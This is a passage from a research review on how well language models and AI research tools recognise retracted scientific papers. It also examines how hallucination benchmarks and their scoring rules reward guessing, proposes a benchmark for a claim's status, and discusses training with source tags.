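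When a model missed a retraction, the reason given was often that the text it had received did not mention one. Thelwall takes this as a sign that the models used only the title and abstract, not what they had learned in training. His prompt may have encouraged this by telling them to answer "from its title and abstract". A prompt that asked the models to draw on their training might have produced more correct answers, so 12% to 18% is not necessarily the best they can do.

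The models recognised retractions much more often when the text was marked as retracted. Three retracted papers had accidentally entered a comparison set, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. With the full text in their context, the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. Three papers are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast with the other 161 is large.

### Knowing and volunteering

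All three models missed the retractions of 125 papers despite being asked directly, so a failure to volunteer the information cannot be the whole problem. The models either lacked the information or could not retrieve it from a title and abstract. Thelwall considers both possibilities, that a model forgot the retraction or that it stored the information in a way that doesn't connect it to the paper's own wording.

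GPT-4o mini may still have been silent in the earlier audit partly because it didn't volunteer what it knew. Suppose it had known that 12% of the same 161 papers were retracted, the lowest rate among the offline models. That would be about 19 papers, and with 30 reports on each, about 570 reports in which it could have mentioned a retraction but didn't. But the researchers never asked GPT-4o mini directly, and it is a different model, so it may have known less. Separating the two explanations would require asking one model both questions about the same papers.

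Someone who wants a reliable literature summary could add "check whether any of these papers have been retracted" to the prompt, which could help with retractions that a model knows about but does not mention. For most of the papers in the offline test, however, the model would probably answer with a confident "no".

### False alarms and invented notices

A model could identify every retracted paper by calling all papers retracted, so an audit also needs sound papers. Thelwall asked his three models about 34,070 articles from eight journals published by MDPI, a large open-access publisher. With the full text in the prompt, the models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times and correctly reported no retraction 48,977 times, an error rate of about 0.1%. This rate covers only about half of the replies, because another 46,968 gave no usable answer. With only titles and abstracts, the models wrongly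 reported a retraction 28 times.

Even such a low error rate can make a warning unreliable, because retracted papers are rare. In the full-text test, the models produced 63 retraction warnings, 55 of them false. A researcher who checked an ordinary reading list with one of these models might find that most of its warnings were wrong.

Some of the false reports were very detailed. For one mathematics article, a model produced an entire retraction notice, with an account of plagiarized passages, a list of the papers they supposedly came from and a signature line for the editor-in-chief. The notice named the wrong journal and described a duplicate publication that had never happened. A specific reason is therefore weak evidence that a retraction is real, and the quickest check is to look for the notice on the journal's site.

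The false reports don't seem to reflect real faults in the papers. When Thelwall asked the models whether articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, the answer was yes for between 58% and nearly 100% of articles, depending on the model and the journal. A manual check of some of these claims found a mix of wrong, trivial and plausible ones. Because the models gave this answer for most articles, it cannot be used to tell which ones a journal has withdrawn.

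Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test by Konradin Metze and colleagues in which false alarms were much more common. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted. The list contained the 50 most-cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else in Retraction Watch's ranking, and his 50 most-cited papers that had not been retracted. The remaining 32 were by other researchers who shared his surname and first initial.

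On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. At those rates, at least a quarter of the Boldt papers that a typical chatbot flagged would have been valid. The higher error rate for Boldt's sound papers suggests that the chatbots partly relied on his reputation. This could happen if training data link a notorious author with retraction more strongly than they link individual papers with their retraction notices. The list was an unusually hard test because only half of Boldt's papers on it were sound.

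Three months later, Metze's team questioned seven of the chatbots again, using the original prompt and a shorter one. Some replies now described papers as "worth double-checking" or likely to be retracted, without committing to an answer. Metze told Retraction Watch that such hedging was useless in practice, which seems too strong. Researchers could use the hedges to decide which papers to check first if the papers a chatbot hedges about are retracted much more often than the rest, though otherwise the hedges would only add work.

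### Answering a research question with sources

Most people who use a chatbot for research start with a topic rather than a particular paper, and the model chooses what to cite. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team tested GPT-4o with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), the model referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three.

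*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, summarizes Gu's study very differently, reporting that ChatGPT used retracted studies without disclosing the retractions in more than 70% of prompts. MIT Technology Review's count is five cases out of 21, or 24%, including those in which ChatGPT advised caution. The magazine's account is probably more reliable, because it interviewed Gu and gives the actual counts.

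Gu's group then ran a larger test, reported in *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that…?" and asked three chatbots each question once.

| Chatbot | Answers that used a retracted paper | Answers that mentioned the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
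|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 74 of 93 | 46 of 93 | 5 of 93 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 of 93 | 15 of 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 93 | 0 of 93 | 82 of 93 |

(The paper's text differs slightly from its table. It gives 47 mentions for ChatGPT and, in one place, 53 uses for Grok 3.)

The question asked for the study that had reached that conclusion, so using a retracted paper was acceptable if the answer mentioned the retraction. By the table's figures, ChatGPT left out the retraction in 28 of the 74 answers that used a retracted paper (38%), and Grok in 37 of 69 (54%). Counting only retracted papers would make DeepSeek look like the safest of the three, but it usually invented a study.

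ChatGPT and Grok often volunteered a retraction in this test, but GPT-4o mini never did so in 6,510 quality reports. The choice of papers may explain part of the difference. Yao and colleagues found their papers by searching PubMed for titles that contained "retracted" or "retraction", so a chatbot that retrieved the current record would often have seen one of those words in the title. They could not determine whether retrieval, training data or design explained the chatbots' different results. The chatbots did not call any of 20 comparison papers retracted, although DeepSeek invented references for all 20.

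Questions that ask which study reached a conclusion are easy to audit but not very typical of what people ask. A patient would be more likely to ask whether a treatment works. The chatbot's answer could then draw on a retracted paper without naming it, and a researcher who counts citations would miss this.

### AI tools made for research

In June 2025 MIT Technology Review tested four AI tools that companies advertise for searching and summarising scientific literature, using questions based on Gu's 21 retracted papers. Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18. None of the tools mentioned a retraction.

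Consensus then began using retraction data from several sources, including publishers and Retraction Watch's database. In a repeat test that August, it cited five of the papers, down from 18. The test covered one tool and 21 papers, and other parts of the tool could have changed in the two months between tests. But the drop is large, and it fits the company's explanation that its search engine had lacked good retraction data.

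Labenbacher and colleagues at the Medical University of Graz in Austria compared research tools with general chatbots between June and September 2025. They tested free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers, ten of them the most cited on Retraction Watch's list and five of them recent retractions. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether a journal had retracted it, and why. They asked each tool every question twice.

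| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers included in topic answers without a warning | Questions on which the rating changed when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 75 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 75 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 75 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 12 of 75 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 17 of 75 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 8 of 75 |
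| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 75 |
| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 8 of 75 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 19 of 75 |

The audit used too few papers to rank the general chatbots reliably. A score of 8 out of 15 is compatible with a long-run success rate from about 30% to 75%. The gap between the general chatbots and the research tools is harder to attribute to chance, since the six chatbots had 36 complete successes in 90 attempts and the three research tools had none in 45. The audit tested a July 2025 version of Consensus, so it may have missed some of the improvement that appeared in August.

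A tool that leaves a retracted paper out of an overview has not necessarily detected the retraction. ScienceOS, for example, included six of the papers without a warning. It never got all five questions right for any paper, so it must have failed at least one of the other three questions on each of the remaining nine. It may have omitted those nine because its database lacked them or it ranked other articles higher. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish these reasons from deliberate exclusion.

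An answer that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" counted as wrong if it did not state the retraction. The scoring was more lenient on the question about why a journal retracted the paper, because that question reveals the retraction and a tool could simply accept the premise. The researchers later added a set of sound papers but used it only for the two topic questions, so they did not measure how often the tools would have called a sound paper retracted.

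Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools did badly because several rely on databases that don't regularly update retraction records. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the library at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, shows how this can happen. Librarians there searched SciSpace for a retracted paper. It returned what seemed to be the original PDF, not marked as retracted, and did not find the retraction notice, which the same journal had published. When they asked SciSpace's chat function whether the article had been retracted, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper."

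This is close to the explanation the offline models gave in Thelwall's test, even though SciSpace can search a large collection of papers. That access did not help because the tool looked for the retraction in a file saved before the paper was retracted.

### Offline models and models that search

The offline models identified 12% to 18% of famous retractions when asked directly, while ChatGPT 5 answered five questions correctly about 8 of 15 papers. The chatbot's task was in some ways harder, so its higher score suggests that search helps. But the two audits used different models, papers and prompts, and none of these studies tested one model on the same papers with and without search. Some of the difference could come from newer training data or a more capable model.

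Search also gives a model more ways to find a retracted paper. Perplexity, Ai2 ScholarQA and Consensus at first used between 11 and 18 of the 21 retracted imaging papers, compared with five for GPT-4o. Whether search improves an answer therefore depends on whether it also retrieves the retraction record.

Most of these audits also used unusually prominent papers, so an offline model's success rate on ordinary retracted papers is likely to be lower still. Prominence may matter less for a tool that searches the web, because a journal can mark an obscure paper as clearly as a famous one. A random sample of retractions would test this.

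### Newer models and research agents

The models in these audits date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several newer generations. There appears to be no published audit of how models from late 2026 handle retracted papers. The older results are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot will miss a retraction, particularly if it searches more often than the audited models did. They are more useful for deciding what to test, because better reasoning alone won't tell a model about a retraction if the notice is missing from both its training data and its search results.

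No such audit appears to exist for research agents either, which search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and draft papers with little supervision. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that these systems could compound errors in the published record. Retrieval might favour positive findings, the model might write them up with too much confidence, and an automated reviewer might then reward the result. Chauhan multiplies an assumed bias at each stage (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) to get a total amplification of about 2.18.

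Chauhan acknowledges that those three numbers are rough estimates based on related research, not measurements of a working agent. An agent could do better than a chatbot because it can search many times and check each source before using it. The paper proposes scoring agents on whether they take retractions into account. A useful test would follow a retracted paper through every stage, since an agent could find the retraction during its search and still fail to mention it in the final draft.

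## How hallucination is measured, and what the scores leave out

Researchers routinely measure hallucination but have audited how models handle retracted papers only a few times. A low hallucination rate may or may not show that a model also treats withdrawn claims properly, depending on what the test compares the model's answer with.

### Errors about the world and errors about a document

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination: factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the documents or instructions the model received. For example, if a paper reports a 12% fall in blood pressure and a model's summary gives 21%, the summary is unfaithful. A summary that repeats a wrong figure from the paper is faithful but factually wrong.

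In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues use two older terms. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK". An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality. A model that correctly reports a retraction may contradict most of its training data.

### Four ways to test a model

The simplest tests, such as TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, use short questions with an answer key. TruthfulQA, the older of the two, covers misconceptions. SimpleQA, from 2024, has 4,326 factual questions, such as one about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. A second language model compares each of the model's answers with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

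The choice of grader can affect the score. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used a language model and a simple text-matching program to grade the same replies to short questions. On a random sample of 240 replies, the language model agreed with hand-checked labels 97.1% of the time and the program 83.8%. On 60 other replies where the two graders disagreed, the language model matched the labels 86.7% of the time and the program 10%. A program that looks for exact wording can reject a correct answer if the answer key doesn't include that phrasing.

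Long answers need a different method, because a biography or a literature review can be partly right. A language model first splits the text into separate claims. It or another program then checks each claim against a reference source, such as an encyclopedia or search results, and the score is the share of claims that the source supports. If a biography contains 40 claims and two are false, its error rate is 5%. Kalai and colleagues fit long answers into their theory by counting any response that contains a falsehood as an error, so the whole biography would count as an error. Counting claims also lets a model improve its score by writing ten safe sentences instead of forty informative ones.

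To test a summary, a person or a program compares it with the source document. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, a review of tests for medical summaries, groups the criteria that evaluators use. One is hallucination, or information that doesn't follow from the source. Another is omission, or leaving out something a medical professional would have included. Evaluators may also check whether the conclusions are as confident and specific as those in the source. A summary that changes "may reduce pain" to "reduces pain" would fail that check, although it adds no new subject matter.

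The fourth method needs no answer key or reference document. A tester gives a model the same question several times and measures how much the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT compares whole passages in this way. Another measure, semantic entropy, first groups answers that mean the same thing. In its simplest form, the calculation uses the share of answers in each group:

entropy = −(share₁ × ln share₁ + share₂ × ln share₂ + …)

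When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday in day-month format, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each answer forms its own group with a share of one third, so the entropy is 1.10. If all three answers had been 3 July, the entropy would have been zero, but the answer would still have been wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Terven and colleagues note that any method based on agreement can miss consistent errors.

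### The most accurate model can make the most errors

In a short-question test, a model can answer each question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline. Accuracy counts only correct answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran SimpleQA on two OpenAI models from 2025 for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026).

| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
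|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer, out of all questions | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Wrong, out of questions it tried to answer | 78.9% | 56.5% |
| Wrong, out of questions it did not get right | 96.7% | 24.8% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first three. o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A "hallucination rate" also means little without its denominator. The same replies give GPT-5-mini a rate of 21%, 57% or 25%, depending on the denominator.

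GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from declining to guess. When GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per hundred than it did without that instruction and got about six more right, so roughly nine in ten of the additional answers were wrong.

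In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran the same test on four stronger models. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers twice and declines if it finds that the two answers disagree. The percentages of wrong and missing answers below come from subtracting their published scores, so they may be off by a point due to rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
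|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but made fewer errors than GPT-5 or Grok 4. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, Claude moves from last place to second. The check removed at least a third of every model's errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who reports only accuracy has a reason not to use the check. Kalai and colleagues kept the default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is a weak basis for ranking the companies. All four companies have since released newer models, whose rates may be quite different.

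### Why binary grading rewards guessing

Binary grading gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess is worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero. On average, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why hallucinations persist after pretraining. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

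"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks to see how many reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give a fair reply with factual errors a five or six and an unhelpful one a three or four, so a model could still score better by inventing an answer than by admitting it doesn't know.

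Kalai and colleagues do not expect another specialised hallucination test to solve the problem, because admitting uncertainty lowers a model's score on most other tests. By contrast, they argue, one test can discourage models from starting replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word does not lower their scores elsewhere. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search finds nothing useful.

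Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The instructions give a threshold, t, and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average value of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, and so does the *Nature* paper.) A model that is 60% confident should then decline:

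- With the penalty, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points.
- With binary grading, answering is worth +0.6 points.

Some school exams have long worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The *Nature* paper mainly uses an equivalent version that gives t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, the same model would average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining.

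Stating the scoring rule matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. Wrongly guessing what an acronym stands for does less harm than wrongly guessing how many people a lift can carry. When the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious model or a bold one scores better, and developers have no agreed way to choose between the two models. One model can in principle do well at every penalty setting if the penalty is stated.

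The agreement check improved the scores of all four models under stated penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, so the scores no longer discouraged its use. The check also appeared to help with no penalty, but in that case the researchers had replaced it with a different step. The prompt forbade abstention, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

The argument establishes an incentive but doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in current models results from it. In OpenAI's plain-language account, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and a developer can train for honesty while publishing accuracy scores. The *Nature* paper also acknowledges that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could therefore learn to be careful when the prompt states a scoring rule but keep guessing in ordinary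 use.

### Whether models follow the stated rule

The rule works as intended only if a model estimates its chance of being right and compares that estimate with the threshold. The four models in the *Nature* paper declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the agreement check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

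Moon tested smaller open models in November 2026 and found little sign that they used the threshold. The main experiment covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, each saved at a different stage of training as an assistant. On 500 short questions, Moon separately varied the threshold and whether to include an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

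| Change to the prompt | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Adding the reply line, threshold 0.75 | 20% → 91% |
| Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, with the reply line | 93% → 92% |
| Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, without the reply line | 24% → 19% |

The table shows that the models responded to the wording, though the first row alone might suggest that they had become careful about errors. Without the reply line, they declined slightly less often when the penalty for mistakes rose. Some also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for one version.

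With the reply line, the models already declined 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, which left little room for an increase. But the rate also rose little, by at most 3.4 percentage points, in four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions. Moon's design also cannot rule out that stating a threshold changed how confident a model was.

Moon tested whether the models lacked only a confidence estimate by giving them one. Each prompt included the model's earlier answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, and the model had to decide whether to submit the answer. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they still hardly adjusted when they had to judge their own answers without being given the probability.

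Models have some information about their errors. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered questions and later had the option to abstain. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, they abstained more often on questions they had got wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, abstained on 29.2% of the SimpleQA questions it had missed and 7.6% of those it had answered correctly. This signal is useful, but Gemini 3 Flash still managed the risk poorly, because it answered about 70% of the questions it had missed.

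A high answer rate does not always mean that a model has ignored the penalty. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) gave two scoring rules to two models that process images and text. The mild rule was 3 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the harsh rule was 1 point and −4. On one set of 644 questions, InternVL3.5 30B answered 100% under the mild rule and 99.8% under the harsh one. Under the harsh rule, 82.3% of its answers were right, for an average of about +0.11 points per answer. Answering almost everything was therefore better than declining everything, though a model that could recognise its errors would have scored higher.

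Moon, an independent researcher, reported this experiment in a preprint, and the results may not apply to the largest models. But they do show that a single abstention rate is not enough to judge a scoring rule. A tester also needs to know whether abstention changes with the threshold and whether the model declines the questions it would have got wrong.

### Fabricated references in published papers

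Benchmarks use questions that testers choose, but researchers can also measure hallucination outside the laboratory by looking for fabricated references, which can survive in print and which anyone can check by searching for the title. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University's School of Nursing led two large audits of this kind in 2026, one of medical papers in *The Lancet* and one of science and engineering papers in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

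*Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) carries Columbia's account of the second audit, in which Topaz and colleagues examined 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science, published between January 2023 and March 2026. A program checked the 21.6 million references that included a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles. It classed a reference as fabricated if it could not find the cited title in online databases. It found 1,135 such references in 619 papers. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated.

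The share of affected papers rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 15.4 in 2025 and 23.0 in the first quarter of 2026. The program's mistakes are unlikely to explain the rise, unless its error rate was much higher on recent papers. The audit may have missed many cases, because it did not check references without a DOI. Physics had the highest rate, at 25.6 per 10,000 papers over the whole period, and chemistry the lowest, at 4.3. Just 27 papers contained more than a third of the fabricated references.

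The earlier *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of 2.5 million medical papers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

These rates look very different from those in tests of the models themselves, largely because the denominators differ.

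| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit, early 2026 | Medical papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 277 papers |
| *PNAS* audit, first quarter of 2026 | Science and engineering papers with at least one | 1 in 435 papers |
| *PNAS* audit, whole period | Fabricated references among those with a DOI | About 1 in 19,000 references |
| Preprint by Topaz's team, September 2026 | Fabricated references among those that 26 language models supplied on medical subjects | 55% of references |

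Authors write most references themselves, and some authors, reviewers and editors catch mistakes before publication, so the audits of published papers cannot show how often a chatbot invents a reference. They also cannot show that a chatbot invented any particular one, because authors make errors too, as Spider's Web's Polish report on the audit, *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), points out. The timing of the rise fits the spread of chatbots, and the cause is clearer in some individual cases. Researchers at a Korean institute, for instance, withdrew a published paper because AI had made up 11 of its references.

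Tests of chatbots also differ in what they count. *AI in conjunctivitis research* defines the hallucination rate as the share of a model's references that are "fake or inaccurate", and it counts irrelevant references among these. A real paper on the wrong subject would therefore raise this rate but pass the *PNAS* check.

A retracted paper would also pass the *PNAS* check. It has a title, real authors and a working DOI, so a program that checks only whether the paper exists would not flag it. Topaz and colleagues recommend automatic reference checks when authors submit a paper. Journals that adopt them could look up retractions at the same time, but that would be a separate check using different data.

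### How a withdrawn claim can pass

All four laboratory methods have the same gap. Wang and Fan's retracted meta-analysis could appear in each kind of test, and a model could pass without mentioning the retraction.

| Method | Possible test item | Why the answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | "What effect on learning performance did Wang and Fan report?" | They reported 0.867, and the retraction did not change that |
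| Long answer split into claims | An overview of research on ChatGPT in education | Many papers that cite the finding appear to support it |
| Summary compared with its source | A summary of the original paper | The paper's text asserts the finding |
| Agreement across samples | "Does ChatGPT improve learning?" | The model may give the same favourable answer every time |

These passes are not exactly grading errors, because a summary should not change the paper's result, and someone who asks what the paper reported should be told 0.867. The problem arises when a reader takes a high score as evidence that the model's claims still stand.

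An outdated answer key is worse, because it can penalise the better answer. Suppose that in the summer of 2025 a tester wrote the question "Did a 2025 meta-analysis establish that ChatGPT greatly improves learning?" and put "yes" in the key. A model that answers "No, the journal retracted it" in late 2026 would lose the point. With a threshold of 0.75, it would lose three more. Error penalties discourage guessing, but they also increase the number of points a model loses when the key is wrong.

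Calibration scores have the same limitation. When a calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time, but "right" again means agreement with the answer key. Calibration also doesn't measure hallucination. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it always gave a wrong answer and stated 0% confidence.

### What a test of claim status would need

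Each item in a test of claim status would need a date as well as a claim, because a claim's status can change. The answer key would give the status on that date and identify the document that established it, such as a retraction notice or a rival study. A useful test would vary how much the questions reveal about a claim's status and include sound papers on similar subjects.

| Item | Good answer | Failure it would detect |
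|---|---|---|
| A plain question about a retracted finding | Answers from the remaining evidence and does not count the withdrawn paper | Using the paper without a warning |
| The same question, dated before the retraction | Treats the paper as published evidence, with any doubts known then | Suspicion that ignores the date |
| A direct question about whether a journal retracted the paper | Gives the retraction, or admits that it could not check | Missing information |
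| The same direct question about a comparable sound paper | Finds no retraction | False alarms |
| A request to summarise the paper, with the notice supplied | Summarises the finding and reports the withdrawal | Ignoring a notice in the context |
| A question about a paper retracted for plagiarism | Reports the withdrawal without calling the finding false | Treating every retraction as a refutation |
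| A question about a disputed finding | Attributes each position to its source | False certainty or false balance |

Running the items with and without web search would help separate what a model has learned from what it can look up. Most of the items should also be about ordinary retractions, since famous ones are easier.

Accuracy alone would be a poor score for this test. With 100 retracted papers and 100 sound ones, a model that called every paper retracted would get half the direct questions right, and so would a model that never reported a retraction. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives both models zero. A model that caught 60 retractions and wrongly flagged five sound papers would score 55 percentage points. The two rates should still appear separately, because a missed retraction and a false accusation harm different people.

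*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that when the context is unreliable, it counts any answer as a failure, even one that matches the key, and lists the lucky matches separately. Under the same rule, a model that endorsed a treatment solely because of a withdrawn trial would fail a status test even if later trials showed that the treatment worked. The paper measures needless abstention only on questions that the model had shown it could answer. A status test also needs to measure needless abstention, or a model could score well by refusing to discuss research.

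But abstaining would often be the wrong answer here. "One trial reported a benefit, but the journal withdrew it, and no other trial has tested the drug" is complete and informative. A grader that sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted could put it in any of the three. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are too simple for hedged answers, and Moon's results show that graders already disagree about them. A language-model grader counted about 20% of the replies to the standard scoring instructions as abstentions, but a program that looked for a declared abstention in the first sentence missed more than a third of those. A status test would need to grade what a reply says about the finding separately from what it says about the paper's standing.

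No published benchmark appears to combine all of this. The retraction audits include direct questions, and some also include sound papers for comparison. The tests of outdated documents vary the date. Retraction databases could easily supply dated answers for thousands of withdrawn papers. Disputed and unverified claims would be much harder to include, because experts would have to judge each one and review the answer key whenever new evidence appeared.

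## Training changes: source tags, citation of training documents and abstention

Developers can tag each training document with its source, train a model to cite the documents behind its answers, or train it to decline questions it would probably get wrong. All three could affect how a model handles a retracted finding, but researchers have mostly judged such changes by accuracy because there is no benchmark for how models treat retracted, disputed or unverified claims.

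### Teaching a model which tag to trust

Slocum and colleagues put disclaimers on false documents, but nothing else in the training data showed the model that such documents were a bad guide to the right answer. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) included that evidence in their training data in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They used random strings as tags, so the model could learn what a tag meant only from the data.

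They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They gave most of them random aliases and wrote short "definitions" that linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with a tag. In the example below, "qwerty" marks reliable definitions and "plomik" marks unreliable ones.

| Stage | Definition | Related question and answer in the training data |
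|---|---|---|
| 1 | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen. (True of Cleopatra) |
| 1 | plomik abc Socrates | Where did abc live? UK. (False of Socrates) |
| 2 | qwerty bgn Darwin | None |
| 2 | plomik qwe Curie | None |

In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. The definitions and questions were in separate documents, so the model had to connect them. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions, and then asked it about the new aliases. For example, a model that had learned that "qwe" was Marie Curie should answer that qwe was a scientist.

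The model learned the new definitions better when they had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and the training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text, which the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

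This is the most encouraging result for labelling, but the effect became noticeable only in models with about a billion weights or more, and it disappeared if the name came before the alias in the definition. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model also did better, for unexplained reasons, on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The model may therefore have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one, although this pattern did not appear when the researchers combined the two stages.

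### What the tag leaves behind

Krasheninnikov and colleagues have only a partial explanation. They measured gradients, the directions in which training on a document would push the model's weights. Gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were closer in direction to those for the matching questions, so learning the definitions also helped with the questions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) instead describes the effect as the model inferring from the first-stage answers that one source is reliable.

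If so, the model doesn't seem to look up the tag when it answers. The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations while it answered questions about an alias. When the tag came first in each definition, as in the main experiment, the probe couldn't identify which tag the definition had carried. The tag had affected how well the model learned a definition, but apparently the model hadn't stored the tag in a form it could report. A model trained with a "withdrawn" tag might likewise be less likely to repeat a finding but unable to say that a journal had retracted it.

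The experiment also treated a definition as useful if it agreed with the rest of the training data, whatever its status. A much-cited finding agrees with hundreds of other documents, so it could count as useful even after being retracted. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to trust conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings in the same way.

Tags for generally reliable sources could even make retractions harder to learn. In one variation, the researchers changed how often each tag was right. When the tags were right half the time, they had no effect on what the model learned. When they were right 95% of the time, the model learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true definitions with the unreliable tag. Retracted papers are rare exceptions in respected journals, so a tag with the journal's name could similarly make a model learn retracted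 claims better. A tag showing each paper's own status would avoid this problem, but only if someone kept it up to date.

### Source names in pretraining

Developers already have the addresses of most web pages, which are one kind of source information. In *Source Prompt* (2023), Xu, Lu and colleagues trained three types of model on texts preceded by the name of their collection, such as "News". They reported better results on Chinese language tests and found that meaningless letters could replace the names.

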